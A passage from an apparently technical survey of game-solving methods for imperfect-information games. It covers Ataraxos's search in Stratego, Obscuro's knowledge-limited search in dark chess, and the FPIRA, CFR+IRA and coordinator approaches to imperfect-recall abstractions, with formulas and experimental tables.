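Ataraxos is designed to forget much of the game. Its networks receive the position as 487 ten-by-ten grids of numbers, 32 of which contain the latest 32 moves, 16 for each player. Its self-play games lasted roughly 1,300 moves on average (208 billion moves over 163 million finished games), so 32 moves are a small part of a typical game.

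The other 455 grids summarise the board and everything that happened earlier. They include:

- the player's own pieces, and the probability of each rank for every enemy piece if the opponent had chosen her set-up and moves at random;
- where each piece started and whether it has moved;
- whether a piece has ever threatened an enemy piece of a given revealed rank, fled from one, or passed up a chance to attack one;
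- where captured pieces started, where they were lost and how.

Ataraxos cannot distinguish two games with the same summary and the same last 32 moves. It treats an enemy piece that fled from a Colonel once, 100 moves ago, the same as one that fled five times. This is imperfect recall. Unlike merging set-ups, it makes a player forget what her opponent did, after she has made many moves while still remembering it. So in general it satisfies neither the definition of A-loss recall nor the conditions for well-formed games.

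The lost history contains useful information. Sokota and colleagues found that the network for hidden pieces performed much better, for the same amount of computation, when it could process the sequence of past positions. The network that chooses moves did not gain similarly in training, because the extra time and memory cancelled the advantage. They expect that more computing power could change this.

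### Searching without the whole public state

Kubíček and Lisý argue that a sound search must cover every history in the public state, which is impossible with 10³³ set-ups. Ataraxos samples instead. Before each move it draws possible arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces from its third network. It then plays out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, with the move network choosing for both sides after the first move. The average result after each candidate move gives its estimated value q, which Ataraxos combines with two other quantities:

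new probability ∝ (e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

Here π is the probability that the move network gives the move, and ρ is its probability if the player picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If two moves have the same π and ρ, Ataraxos plays the one with the higher estimated value about 71% of the time when the gap is 0.02 and about 99% of the time when it is 0.1.

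The formula keeps π because a search from one player's point of view assumes a fixed distribution over the opponent's hidden information. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows the danger of this assumption with a small game. Both players pick heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if both pick heads, 2 if both pick tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player picks heads two-thirds of the time.

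If player 1 assumes that her opponent does this, heads and tails are both worth 2/3 to her, so the search gives her no reason to prefer any strategy. She could end up always picking heads, and an opponent who noticed would always pick tails, leaving her with nothing. With Ataraxos's formula, she would stay close to what she learned in training. If the move network picks heads with probability 2/3, the formula changes that probability to about 0.65, which still guarantees her an average payoff of about 0.65.

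Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributes to playing strength, expressed as an Elo rating like those in chess:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Without ρ | 2174 |
| Without π | 1733 |
| Hidden pieces sampled as if the opponent played at random | 2148 |

Without π, the search made the program much weaker than it was with no search. The paper attributes this to the search exploiting quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. The trained network for hidden pieces seems to matter less, and the confidence interval for the version without it slightly overlaps that of the full search.

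### Match results in place of a guarantee

None of this gives a bound on Ataraxos's exploitability. Computing the best reply to it would mean searching the whole game, so Sokota and colleagues report match results. They calculate that if the two players were equally strong and the games independent, 15 or more wins in the 16 decisive games against Niemeijer would have probability 17/65,536, or about 0.00026. They acknowledge that the games were not independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach between them.

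The match was also an informal test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received $100 for every win. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per player, he played 50 games against the move network without search, losing 26 and winning 21. He then lost 31 and won 14 against the version with search, even though it used set-ups he had already studied. These results make an easily exploitable weakness unlikely, but one strong human's results can't show how much a best reply would win.

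Ataraxos's search makes a single update like those in training, though it can safely take a larger step because the update affects only the current decision and rests on more accurate estimates. Kubicek and colleagues give a partly reassuring theoretical argument that the size of this step limits how much more exploitable the search can make the strategy, but it also limits how much the search can improve it.

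They prove a related bound for searches that run to completion while staying tied to a fixed strategy. If that strategy has exploitability ε, and η measures how strongly the search is tied to it, then solving the whole game this way gives an exploitability of at most

ε + R · √(4ε/η)

where R is the largest payoff. With R = 1, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.46, which is nearly half the value of a win. It drops below 0.05 only if ε is about 0.0001. The proof doesn't cover searches that solve only part of the game, and it concerns strategies for the whole game rather than the separate probabilities at each decision that a neural network produces.

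### Tests in Battleship

Kubicek and colleagues also tested search in Battleship itself, using programs that continue training during play from the current situation. In one version, they assume that the opponent has followed the trained strategy so far. In another, they add an imaginary choice for the opponent between entering the current situation and taking a fixed payoff, so that the search doesn't depend on a particular belief about her past play.

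On a two-by-two board with one ship of length two, they could compute exploitability exactly. Each player has only four placements there, one more than in the four-cell game. Every kind of search they tried improved strategies from early in training, and the safeguarded version did best.

On a larger board, Kubicek and colleagues could only compare programs by playing matches. A program that searched won over 80% of games against one that spent the same extra time on further training instead. Ataraxos's single-step method gained only a little in Battleship, and they suggest that the single step was the limitation.

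These programs sample hidden set-ups instead of merging them, so their results don't show how much an abstraction would lose. Kubíček and Lisý tested LAMIR only on Goofspiel, Oshi-Zumo and the small poker game Leduc hold'em. There appears to be no published test of a learned abstraction in Battleship or Stratego.

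## Dark chess: forgetting what was seen

In Battleship and Stratego, both players learn the result of every shot and every battle. In dark chess, each player sees only part of the board, and what she sees depends on moves her opponent made out of sight. A player with A-loss recall forgets only her own past actions, so a player who forgets what she saw of the board does not have A-loss recall.

### The rules and what each player sees

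Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented dark chess in 1989, according to Stannat (2026), in *Fog of War Chess*. The website chess.com offers it as Fog of War chess. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, with these differences:

- After every move by either side, each player sees her own pieces and the squares to which they could legally move. The rest of the board is dark.
- There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, and nobody warns her when her own king is under attack.
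- If something blocks a pawn, its owner knows that the square in front is occupied but not by what.
- A player whose every move exposes her king must still move, and then loses. In ordinary chess this would be stalemate, a draw.

Under these rules, a player always knows which moves she can make, and she sees an enemy piece only when she could capture it if it were her turn. So a piece often comes into view just after her move and is hidden again by her next turn.

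Both players in dark chess know how many moves they have made, and both know about each capture, because one player loses a piece from a known square and the other sees what she has taken. Almost everything else is private, including where each player's pieces stand.

What a player saw earlier matters even when only three pieces are left. Stannat proved that a king and queen can always capture a lone king if the stronger side knows where the lone king starts. A king and two rooks can also guarantee this, but a king and one rook cannot. In one stage of the queen method, White moves her king and queen side by side along the first two rows, from one edge of the board to the other. If the enemy king hasn't appeared by then, it is on neither row. The queen sees almost nothing of the first row from her last square, so White needs to remember what she saw along the way to draw this conclusion.

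### Two games that differ by one glimpse

In the two lines below, White makes the same moves and Black does not. (Neither side plays well.)

| Move | White, both lines | Black, line A | Black, line B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pawn to e4 | pawn to e6 | pawn to e6 |
| 2 | knight to c3 | queen to g5 | pawn to h6 |
| 3 | knight to f3 | queen to g6 | bishop to e7 |
| 4 | bishop to e2 | pawn to d6 | pawn to d6 |
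| 5 | castles | knight to d7 | knight to d7 |

In line A, White's third move puts a knight on f3, where it attacks g5 and lets her see the black queen on that square. Black then moves the queen to g6, out of sight. In line B, White sees that g5 is empty. At every other point she sees the same squares in both lines, and all of them are empty.

White must now choose her sixth move. In line A, the queen on g6 attacks her pawn on e4, which only the knight on c3 defends. If she moves that knight to a4, she loses the pawn. In line B, nothing attacks the pawn, so the knight is free to move. A player who remembers the glimpse knows that the queen is out and may be near. Suppose an abstraction merges the two lines, so that White no longer knows whether she saw the queen three moves ago.

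### Why this is not A-loss recall

A-loss recall requires that White either reach the same information sets and take the same actions in both lines, or first diverge by choosing different actions at an information set that the lines share.

White's first three moves are the same actions in both lines, because she had seen the same things each time. Her fourth move, bishop to e2, is a different action in each line, because she plays it at a different information set: in line A she has seen the queen, and in line B she has seen an empty g5. The same is true of castling. The lists therefore differ, and the first condition fails. The second fails too, because White chose the same move in both lines at each of the three information sets they share. Black's choice sent her to different information sets, and she has forgotten which ones she went through.

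Her recall is imperfect because she knew about the queen, made two moves with that knowledge, and then forgot it. It would have stayed intact if the glimpse had been hidden from her from the start.

Reordering the player's decisions, as Gimbert and colleagues do, doesn't fix this. White would have to choose her sixth move before her fourth, but she reaches this sixth move only if she has played bishop to e2 and castled. Their more general method still applies, but the game it produces can be exponentially larger than the original.

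Battleship seems to fail only the sufficient condition of Kubíček and Lisý, but dark chess fails the formal definition too.

| Game | What the player forgets | Who decided it | A-loss recall | What she no longer knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goofspiel | the order of her bids | she did | yes | part of what the bids revealed about the opponent's hand |
| Battleship | where she put her ship | she did | yes | how much danger her ship is in |
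| Dark chess | a glimpse of the queen | her opponent did | no | where the queen may be |

### Which well-formed conditions fail

Dark chess has no chance moves, so it meets the chance condition that Lanctot and colleagues set for well-formed games. It fails the other three:

- **Opponent's sequence.** Black's second and third moves differ between the lines, and he knows which he made. No ending after line A has the same sequence for Black as an ending after line B.
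- **Own future.** If White moves her knight to a4, she may find on her next turn that the pawn on e4 has gone. This can happen in line A but not in line B, so some of her futures in line A have no partner.
- **Payoffs.** Payoffs must be proportional at matched endings, but no matching of the endings can satisfy the other conditions.

When a player forgets a ship placement, the merged histories differ for the opponent only in what happens later. In dark chess the opponent has already played different moves in the merged histories, so the merged regrets depend on how often he plays each line, as in phantom tic-tac-toe. Suppose moving the knight gains White 0.3 of a pawn in line B and costs her 0.7 in line A, compared with leaving it on c3. If Black plays line A with probability 0.1 and line B with probability 0.3, the merged regret for moving is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.02, so White does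 better to move the knight if she has forgotten which line was played. If Black instead plays line A with probability 0.2, the regret is 0.09 − 0.14 = −0.05, and she does better to leave it on c3.

### How little the players know in common

Abstraction within public states, which works reasonably well in Goofspiel, has little to hold on to here. Lines A and B themselves belong to the same public state, although both players can tell them apart:

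1. In line A, Black can't see f3, e2 or g1. For all he knows, White's last three moves were pawn to h3, pawn to b3 and rook to b1.
2. If White had played those moves, she would have seen nothing on g5, and Black could have made the moves of line B.
3. If Black had made the moves of line B, he could not rule out that White had played knight to f3, bishop to e2 and castled, which is line B itself.

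In line A, both players can rule out line B, and each knows that the other can. But the chain "I know that you know that I know" fails at the third step, so this is not common knowledge. A position belongs to the *common-knowledge set* if some chain of this kind, however long, connects it to the true position. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, give two positions, each after only two moves by both sides, whose shortest connecting chain has nine steps.

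They also give a lower bound on how large these sets can become. Suppose both players spend their first eight moves advancing every pawn two squares, so that the pawns face each other across the middle of the board, and nobody captures anything. Each player then shuffles the other pieces around on the 24 squares behind her pawns. One bishop has 12 light squares to choose from and the other 12 dark squares. The queen, king, two knights and two rooks share the remaining 22, which gives

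12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / 4 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁹

arrangements, where the division by 4 accounts for the identical knights and rooks. Each player sees none of the other's arrangement, so a single information set can contain about two billion positions. The common-knowledge set contains every pair of arrangements, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. In two-player Texas hold'em the corresponding set never has more than about 1.6 million members.

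Dark chess would be harder than Goofspiel for a program like LAMIR, Kubíček and Lisý's abstraction learner, even though LAMIR's largest Goofspiel games have public states of similar size. In Goofspiel, a player's private information is only which cards she used, while in dark chess her abstract information set would have to describe the arrangement of her own pieces and everything she has seen of her opponent's. LAMIR's 20 abstract sets per public state can record only about as much as four yes-or-no answers.

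A player's private observations narrow the possible positions far more than public information does. Information sets in dark chess often reach a million positions, but they averaged 17,264 in a sample of 1,000 games. A program that keeps its private observations can store the list of possible positions, while the set consistent with public information alone is too large to enumerate.

### The 2021 program

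Earlier search methods for games with hidden information, including those used in superhuman poker programs, began by building the whole common-knowledge set. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, proposed leaving most of it out. Their *knowledge-limited subgame solving* optimises the player's strategy only for the positions she considers possible and keeps it fixed everywhere else at a *blueprint*, a strategy computed beforehand.

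They proved that this can make a strategy much worse. Chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it to player 1. Both players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins if the choices match. Suppose player 1's blueprint is to play heads with probability 0.52 whatever the number. Player 2 can then win at most 52% of the time, by always playing heads. When player 1 sees the number 37 and searches, she treats her play at the other 99 numbers as fixed, so the best way to bring her overall average closer to 50% is to play tails every time at 37. But she reasons the same way at every other number, so she always plays tails, and player 2 can win every time by playing tails too. Each change would have helped if it were the only one, unlike in the two-pick game, where no single change helped.

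The program can restore safety by saving each search result into the blueprint and using it only in later games, or by restricting the information sets at which it searches. If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, only an opponent who abandons equilibrium play can exploit the result. None of these options was practical for dark chess, because nobody could compute a blueprint. Even without these safeguards, searching at every information set reduced exploitability in nine of ten small test games. The exception was a game built to resemble the coin example.

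The resulting dark chess program beat a simpler program 59.5–40.5 but lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the highest-rated player on chess.com's main list. It often gained a large advantage and then lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

### How Obscuro searches

Zhang and Sandholm's new program, Obscuro, has no abstraction and no blueprint for the whole game. Before each move it does the following.

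1. **List every possible position.** Obscuro stores all positions consistent with everything it has seen since the start. After each enemy move it generates every move Black could have made and deletes the results that contradict its view. In line A, the position from line B is not on the list, because Black's five moves there leave none for a trip to g5. The glimpse therefore still counts three moves later, even though the list holds positions and not the order of moves that led to them.
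2. **Choose a sample.** Obscuro starts with the possible positions that its previous search already covered. If there are fewer than 256, it adds random ones from the list, and assumes that in these the opponent knows the exact position.
3. **Cut the old search tree.** It keeps the positions it considers possible, and those that the opponent might consider possible in one of them. In line A, that includes White having played pawn to h3, since Black could believe this. It drops line B, which lies further along the chain. This way Obscuro can take account of what its opponent doesn't know, and so bluff, without following the chain any further.
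4. **Solve and grow the tree together.** One processor thread runs PCFR+, a fast variant of CFR, on the current tree, while two others add new positions to it. The ordinary chess program Stockfish 14 estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see the whole board.
5. **Pick a move.** Obscuro uses the latest strategy, not the average. If it judges this strategy safe, it chooses randomly among at most three moves, and otherwise it plays the most likely one.

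The 2021 program froze its own strategy at the positions that only the opponent considers possible. Obscuro reconsiders its strategy there too, a change that Zhang and Sandholm call *knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving*. In the coin game, the search at 37 would then adjust the strategy for all 100 numbers jointly and could find a plan that plays heads half the time overall. But the player carries out only the part of the plan for 37, so searches at different numbers might produce incompatible plans.

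A player must choose some moves at random, because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect see the whole board. After White opens with pawn to c4 and Black replies with pawn to d5, White can move her queen to a4, attacking the black king along an open diagonal. Black can't see the queen there, and if he fails to block the line, he loses on the next move. Obscuro makes this queen move only occasionally, but that is enough to force Black to guard against it. In 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves, all because one side had not guarded against such a queen move. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are probably consistent with optimal play, since players must sometimes call a bluff and be wrong.

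### Results against the earlier program and people

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro won | Drew | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| The top-ranked player (2318) | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The games against people gave each side three minutes plus two seconds per move, and Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with six processor cores. The researchers excluded 17 further games, for instance because an opponent disconnected or lost on purpose. The match against the top player took two days, so he could study the first ten games overnight. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this lopsided would have probability 0.0118. Twenty games are enough to show that Obscuro was stronger than this opponent, but not to measure how much a player with months to look for weaknesses could win.

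Zhang and Sandholm also switched off one feature at a time and played the full program against each weakened version. The full program scored 70.2% against a version that randomised freely among moves, and 58.0% against one that froze the same strategies as the 2021 program. Replacing Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares weakened the program most, and the full program scored 81.9% against that version. But even that version scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish, so the gains did not come from chess knowledge alone.

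### Which guarantees remain

Obscuro never merges information sets within its search tree, so the usual CFR guarantee applies to the tree it is solving. At each step of growing the tree, one player explores, trying every move now and then, while the other follows the current strategy, and they swap roles. A position that neither player's strategy leads to may never enter the tree, but it can't affect the equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm prove the stronger result that, with unlimited time, the average strategies approach an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game.

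The theorem covers a search of the whole game from the start. In practice, with five seconds per move, the tree reached about 11 single moves ahead, in games that lasted 117 on average. Four things separate such a search from the theorem:

- The cut in step 3 may discard positions that matter. Like its predecessor, the method has no worst-case safety guarantee.
- Stockfish's estimates ignore hidden information, so they give no credit for a well-hidden queen.
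- Obscuro plays the latest strategy, while the proof concerns the average. In tests, a player could typically gain about half a pawn against the latest strategy within the tree.
- Limiting the random choice to three moves makes the program stronger in matches, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Safety is hard even to define here. A safe search leaves the player no more exploitable than her blueprint did, but Obscuro's only blueprint is what remains of its previous search, which doesn't specify a strategy for the rest of the game. Liu and colleagues published a safe version of knowledge-limited search in 2023. Zhang and Sandholm decided against it because it keeps the new strategy close to the old one, which is a poor constraint when the old one came from a shallow search. The safe version also drops the positions that only the opponent considers possible, and so loses the longer bluffs.

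The method depends on the list in step 1 staying short. Kubíček and Lisý write that knowledge-limited search remains intractable in the large Goofspiel games they studied, and Stratego has far too many set-ups to list. For such games, Zhang and Sandholm suggest sampling positions from a model of the opponent's behavior and learning the evaluation by self-play.

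## Restoring forgotten information while the game is being solved

Obscuro stores every position consistent with its observations, which is practical only while the list stays short. A program can instead start with an abstraction in which players forget almost everything, then restore information wherever forgetting it does harm. *Automated construction of bounded-loss imperfect-recall abstractions in extensive-form games* (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2020) presents two algorithms that work this way, FPIRA and CFR+IRA. Kubíček and Lisý cite this article on A-loss recall.

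Čermák and colleagues described both algorithms in their 2018 preprint. The algorithms can start from any abstraction, such as one made by a poker expert. If there is none, the program merges all of a player's information sets at which she has made the same number of moves and has the same number of actions available. In Goofspiel 5, this leaves each player with five sets, one for each number of cards left in her hand. She forgets which cards these are and who won the earlier rounds, so she can only make decisions like "play the second of my three cards". Storing this abstraction takes no memory, since the program can work out the merged set from the number of moves and the number of actions.

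### FPIRA: comparing each update with the full game

FPIRA, short for Fictitious Play for Imperfect Recall Abstractions, builds on a method from 1949. In fictitious play, the players take turns. Each finds a best reply to the opponent's average strategy so far and mixes it into her own average, where all her replies have equal weight. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to an equilibrium. FPIRA stores the averages only for the merged sets, and each turn goes as follows:

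1. The player computes her best reply in the full game, with perfect memory.
2. The reply may call for different actions at information sets that the abstraction has merged. In that case FPIRA splits the merged set into groups that share an action, plus one group for the sets that the reply never visits.
3. FPIRA computes the player's new average twice, once on the merged sets and once on the original ones.
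4. It compares the two averages against every pure strategy of the opponent. If each of these earns the same against both, the abstraction stays as it is. Otherwise FPIRA separates every original set that the reply visits and keeps the average from the full game.

A merged set can therefore split because the best reply requires different actions there (step 2) or because the merged average would give some opponent a different payoff (step 4). The comparison in step 4 takes only two passes through the game tree, one to find the opponent's largest gain and one to find the largest loss.

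In an example from Čermák and colleagues, player 1 picks a or b and then c or d, but the abstraction makes her forget the first pick. Player 2 picks e or f. Player 1 starts with the plan "b, then d", and player 2 starts with e.

- **Iteration 1.** Player 1's best reply to e is "b, then c". She now always picks b and follows it with c or d half the time each. The two averages agree.
- **Iteration 2.** Player 2's best reply is f, so he now plays e and f half the time each. The abstraction merges none of his sets.
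- **Iteration 3.** Player 1's best reply is "a, then d". It visits only one half of the merged set, so step 2 has nothing to split.

The new reply has a weight of 1/3 and her earlier average 2/3. In the full game, only the new reply ever reaches the decision after a, so she always plays d there. After b, she still plays c and d half the time each. In the abstract game she has a single probability for d, and it becomes 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. The two averages give her four plans different probabilities:

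| Plan | Updated in the full game | Updated in the abstract game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, then c | 0 | 1/9 |
| a, then d | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| b, then c | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| b, then d | 1/3 | 4/9 |

The full-game update gives equal weight to the three plans player 1 has used. The abstract update also gives some weight to "a, then c", which she has never used. If player 2 picks f, he earns 1 against the full-game average but 2/3 against the abstract average. FPIRA therefore splits the merged set into its two parts, which makes the abstraction the same as the full game.

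Against f, the abstract average is better for player 1, but FPIRA still splits the set because it tests for any difference in either direction. This strict test keeps the convergence proof short. If FPIRA's averages and those of ordinary fictitious play earn the same against every pure strategy, the best replies are also the same, as long as both methods break ties in the same way. Mixing in the reply then changes the payoffs in the same proportion in both, and step 4 ensures that merging adds no difference. By induction, FPIRA's strategies are exactly as exploitable as those of fictitious play in every iteration, even though they may assign different probabilities, so FPIRA also converges, and at the same speed.

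An earlier version, in *An Algorithm for Constructing and Solving Imperfect Recall Abstractions* (Cermak, Bošanský and Lisý, 2017), needed a much larger starting abstraction. Both versions save memory on the stored average strategies, but an iteration takes about three times as long as one of fictitious play.

### CFR+IRA: sampling regrets to find bad merges

CFR+IRA runs CFR+ on the abstraction and stores regrets and average strategies only for the merged sets, except that it also tracks separate regrets for a small random sample of the original sets. It uses these sampled regrets in two tests.

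The first test compares a sampled set's own average regret after t updates with regret matching's usual limit of Δ√A/√t, where Δ is the payoff range and A the number of actions. If the regret exceeds this limit, merging must be the cause, so CFR+IRA removes the set from its group and resets its regrets to zero. The program draws a new sample after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on iterations, which gives later samples more time to reveal problems that develop slowly.

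The second test is a heuristic that uses data from a single iteration. For each sampled set, CFR+IRA lists the actions whose regret is within 1/(5√t) of the highest. Sets with the same list stay together, and the others split off.

In the two-pick game with M = 10, CFR never left its starting point because the regrets of +5 and −5 for picking L a second time cancelled. The heuristic would detect this in the first iteration, since the best second pick is L after L and R after R. The first test would take until player 1's tenth update. Payoffs after a first L range from −10 to +1, so the limit is 11√2/√t, or about 15.6/√t, which first drops below 5 at that update.

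The heuristic is not enough by itself, as Čermák and colleagues show with two merged sets whose payoffs alternate between two patterns:

| | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd iterations | c earns 0, d earns 1 | c earns 0, d earns 10 |
| Even iterations | c earns 10, d earns 0 | c earns 1, d earns 0 |

In every iteration the same action is best at both sets, so the heuristic never separates them. But over time c is much better at the first set and d at the second. With the sets merged, the player chooses each action half the time and earns 2.75 on average, while separate strategies would earn 5. The first test would detect this difference because it adds up regrets over many iterations.

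### A guarantee that arrives very late

Čermák and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a player's average regret in the full game is at most

R/T ≤ Δ · N · (√A/√T + α/∛T + 1/T)

where N is the number of her information sets in the full game and α depends on δ, the sample size and the size of the game. The cube root makes this slower than CFR's usual 1/√T. It comes from the early iterations, before all the necessary splits have happened, for which the proof assumes the worst possible regret. Their number grows like the two-thirds power of T, so their share of the run shrinks only like 1/∛T.

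The theorem applies only to runs of more than α³ iterations, and α³ is larger than 2 to the power of the number of information sets. The constant α is this large because the proof allows for a case in which the program must take every original set out of its group, one at a time and in a fixed order, drawing each one at random when its turn comes. The smallest games in the experiments have about 10,000 information sets, so the theorem begins to apply only after more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ iterations. The proof shows that CFR+IRA eventually converges, but it gives no useful estimate of when.

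The proof also does not seem to address the problem that Lanctot raised about averages. A regret bound carries over to the average strategy of the full game, but CFR+IRA keeps one average for each merged set. This matters less in practice, because the program computes best responses to its averages in the full game and stops only when their exploitability is low enough.

### Memory and time in three kinds of games

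The experiments used three kinds of games:

- **Goofspiel** with five or six cards, where the payoff is the difference in points.
- **A pursuit game** on a graph. An attacker tries to reach a goal while a defender moves two units to catch him, and both see only what is within two steps. The attacker gets 2 for reaching the goal, −1 if he is caught, and 0 if time runs out after five or six moves.
- **Poker** with twelve cards in four ranks, one private card each, one shared card and two betting rounds. The versions allow up to two or four raises in a row.

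The smaller version of each game has about 10⁴ information sets and the larger about 10⁵. Čermák and colleagues compared their algorithms with the double-oracle method, which also grows a small game until it is good enough. That method limits the players to a few actions, adds new ones when a best reply in the full game calls for them, and solves each intermediate game by linear programming. The table gives the size of the game that each method had built by the time the two players' exploitabilities added up to 0.05, as a percentage of the information sets in the full game:

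| Game | CFR+IRA | FPIRA | Double oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit, 5 moves | 9.5% | 19.6% | 24.0% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 3.1% | 15.6% | 17.2% |
| Poker, up to 2 raises | 14.9% | 42.9% | 47.8% |
| Pursuit, 6 moves | 2.0% | too slow | 13.3% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2.4% | too slow | 12.0% |
| Poker, up to 4 raises | 0.9% | too slow | 4.0% |

In the largest poker game tested, CFR+IRA needed only about 3,000 of roughly 300,000 information sets. It started from a crude, automatically generated abstraction, so it required no knowledge of poker.

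These percentages leave out some memory. CFR+IRA tracked separate regrets for 100 sets in the smaller games and 1,000 in the larger ones, which adds 1% or less. It also records where the original sets went after a split. In the smaller poker game, these records covered 22.1% of all information sets, more than the abstraction itself contained, though each record is a single integer. FPIRA also stores a value for each game state it visits while computing a best reply, and in the smaller poker game there were more of these values than information sets. The double-oracle method's payoff table was 3.5 times the number of information sets. Counting everything, CFR+IRA used at most a tenth as much memory as either of the other two methods.

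The double-oracle method was faster than CFR+IRA. In the five-move pursuit game, it reached an exploitability of 0.01 in 19 seconds with 1 GB of memory. CFR+IRA needed 38 MB and took 38 seconds when it tracked 1,000 sets, or 200 seconds when it tracked 100. The comparison is rough because the double-oracle program used a commercial solver and the others ran on general-purpose Java code. CFR+IRA took about as long as ordinary CFR+ in the smaller pursuit and Goofspiel games and longer in the larger games.

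Without the heuristic, CFR+IRA converged much more slowly in all three kinds of games. The test with the guarantee is therefore too slow to be useful without the heuristic, which has no guarantee.

Čermák and colleagues expect the percentage to keep falling as games grow because it fell across three sizes of poker, a small sample from one family of games. The required precision also differs between games, since an exploitability of 0.05 is a bigger error in the pursuit game, where payoffs range from −1 to 2, than in Goofspiel, where a player can win by many points.

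### The full game tree remains

Both algorithms save memory but not time. Each iteration of CFR+IRA traverses the whole tree of the original game, as CFR+ does, and FPIRA computes its best responses on that same tree. The stopping test also requires computing best responses in the full game.

According to Čermák's thesis, a strategy for limit Texas hold'em takes 262 terabytes of memory. If 0.9% of that were enough there as well, the strategy would fit into a little over two terabytes, but each iteration would still have to cover a game with about 10¹⁸ states. Stratego is far larger still, too large for this method. For poker, Čermák and colleagues suggest starting from the abstractions that strong programs already use and writing code specifically for the game, but they didn't test either idea.

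A designer can also leave the abstraction unchanged and look for the best strategy it allows. *Combining Incremental Strategy Generation and Branch and Bound Search* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) speeds up the branch-and-bound method of Bošanský and colleagues by building only the parts of the game that the search needs, as the double-oracle method does. Čermák reports that the faster method solved some games with up to 5 × 10⁹ states in about an hour, and that some strategies took only 0.03% of the space of a full-game strategy. The method finds the best guarantee for a forgetful player, which is an NP-hard problem. It doesn't change the abstraction, so the strategy it finds will still be poor if the merged sets rule out good play.

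### Remembering the plan instead of the cards

Carminati and colleagues treat a forgetful player as a team whose members cannot talk during play. They convert the forgetful game into an equivalent game with perfect recall, in which a coordinator makes the player's decisions. The coordinator knows only what the player will never forget, but it remembers every instruction it has given.

In one version of Kuhn poker, player 1 forgets her card after passing, so the coordinator doesn't know it. The coordinator therefore begins with a *prescription*, an instruction for every card she might hold, such as "pass with the 1 or the 2, bet with the 3". There are 2³ = 8 prescriptions. If she passes under the example prescription and faces a bet, the coordinator can rule out the 3. Its *belief*, the set of histories that are still possible, then contains only hands with the 1 or the 2, and the coordinator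 must choose one action for both.

Besides her opening decision, the coordinator has one decision for each of the seven groups of cards with which she might have passed, so the new game has eight decision points for her instead of four. She recovers whatever information she could work out from her own plan. If the plan was to pass with every card, she learns nothing and has to play all three cards the same way.

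In the two-pick game, the coordinator remembers the first pick and repeats it, which raises player 1's guarantee from −1 to 0. The coordinator's strategies correspond to the *mixed* strategies of the forgetful player. An equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists, and CFR finds one because the new game has perfect recall. In contrast, CFR+IRA and FPIRA produce behavioural strategies that are close to an equilibrium of the original game, in which no player forgets anything.

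The new game also uses up some of the memory that a designer saved by merging information sets.

### When the compact version stays small

The coordinator's game can be far larger than the original. But different sequences of instructions often lead to the same belief, after which play continues in the same way. Carminati and colleagues store each belief once and let several paths lead to it, which turns the tree into a *directed acyclic graph*, a tree whose branches may rejoin. CFR produces the same strategies on this graph as on the tree. In a three-player version of Leduc hold'em with a team of two, the original game had 12,688 histories, the coordinator's game had 1.3 million, and the team's graph had 49,005 connections.

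The size of the graph is bounded by |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of histories in the game and b is the largest number of actions at a decision. It depends mainly on k, which measures forgetting. k is the number of information sets, including the current one, that a player may have passed through by some point in the game and that no later set lets her remember. In forgetful Kuhn poker, k is 4, for the three opening sets and the one where she faces a bet. If the players remember all their own actions, the bound on the work in each iteration improves to about 3ᵏ|H| log A, where A is the number of different actions in the game, because a program can replace a choice among many actions with a series of yes-or-no choices.

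Carminati and colleagues argue that when players forget their own actions, b has to stay in the bound, even if the game has only one player. They turn the problem of finding a given number of points in a network that are all linked to each other into a game of this kind. If an algorithm could solve such games in time equal to some function of k times a polynomial in the size of the game, it could solve the network problem equally fast, which they assume to be impossible.

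In the experiments, two players teamed up against a third. The comparison method was column generation, which solves a small game with a few complete plans for the team and keeps adding the best new plan. The times below are for a precision of 0.0001 and include building the graph:

| Game | Histories | k | CFR on the graph | Column generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leduc hold'em, 3 ranks, 1 bet | 12,688 | 6 | 0.5 seconds | 46 seconds |
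| Leduc hold'em, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 seconds | over 6 hours |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1.6 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 seconds |

The graph's size depends much more on k than on the number of histories. Kuhn poker with twelve cards is a tiny game, but with k = 24 its graph did not fit into 60 GB.

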